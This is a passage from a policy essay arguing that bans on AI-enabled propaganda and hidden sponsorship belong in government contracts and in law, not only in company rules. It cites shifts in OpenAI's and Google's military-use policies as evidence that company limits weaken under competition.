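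Competition weakens any limit set by a single company. OpenAI signed its classified agreement the day after Anthropic refused, and Google and xAI soon made similar deals. Companies also change their rules. OpenAI banned military uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025.

Companies should write the bans on hidden sponsorship and on telling civilians falsehoods into their government contracts, and publish any exceptions. A company that suspects a breach should be able to report it to an inspector or a congressional committee as well as to the customer. OpenAI has already proposed, for high-risk government work, audit logs and software that detects misuse. An inspector could use both to check a PSYOP unit.

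A contract alone gives a company little power, because its main remedy for a breach is to stop serving the customer, which may then punish it. A law would also bind any company that replaced it. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the most consequential questions should go through "the democratic process" and supports laws on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses. OpenAI should add propaganda to that list. If Congress banned lying to foreign civilians, every contract that allows "all lawful purposes" would exclude such lies without renegotiation.
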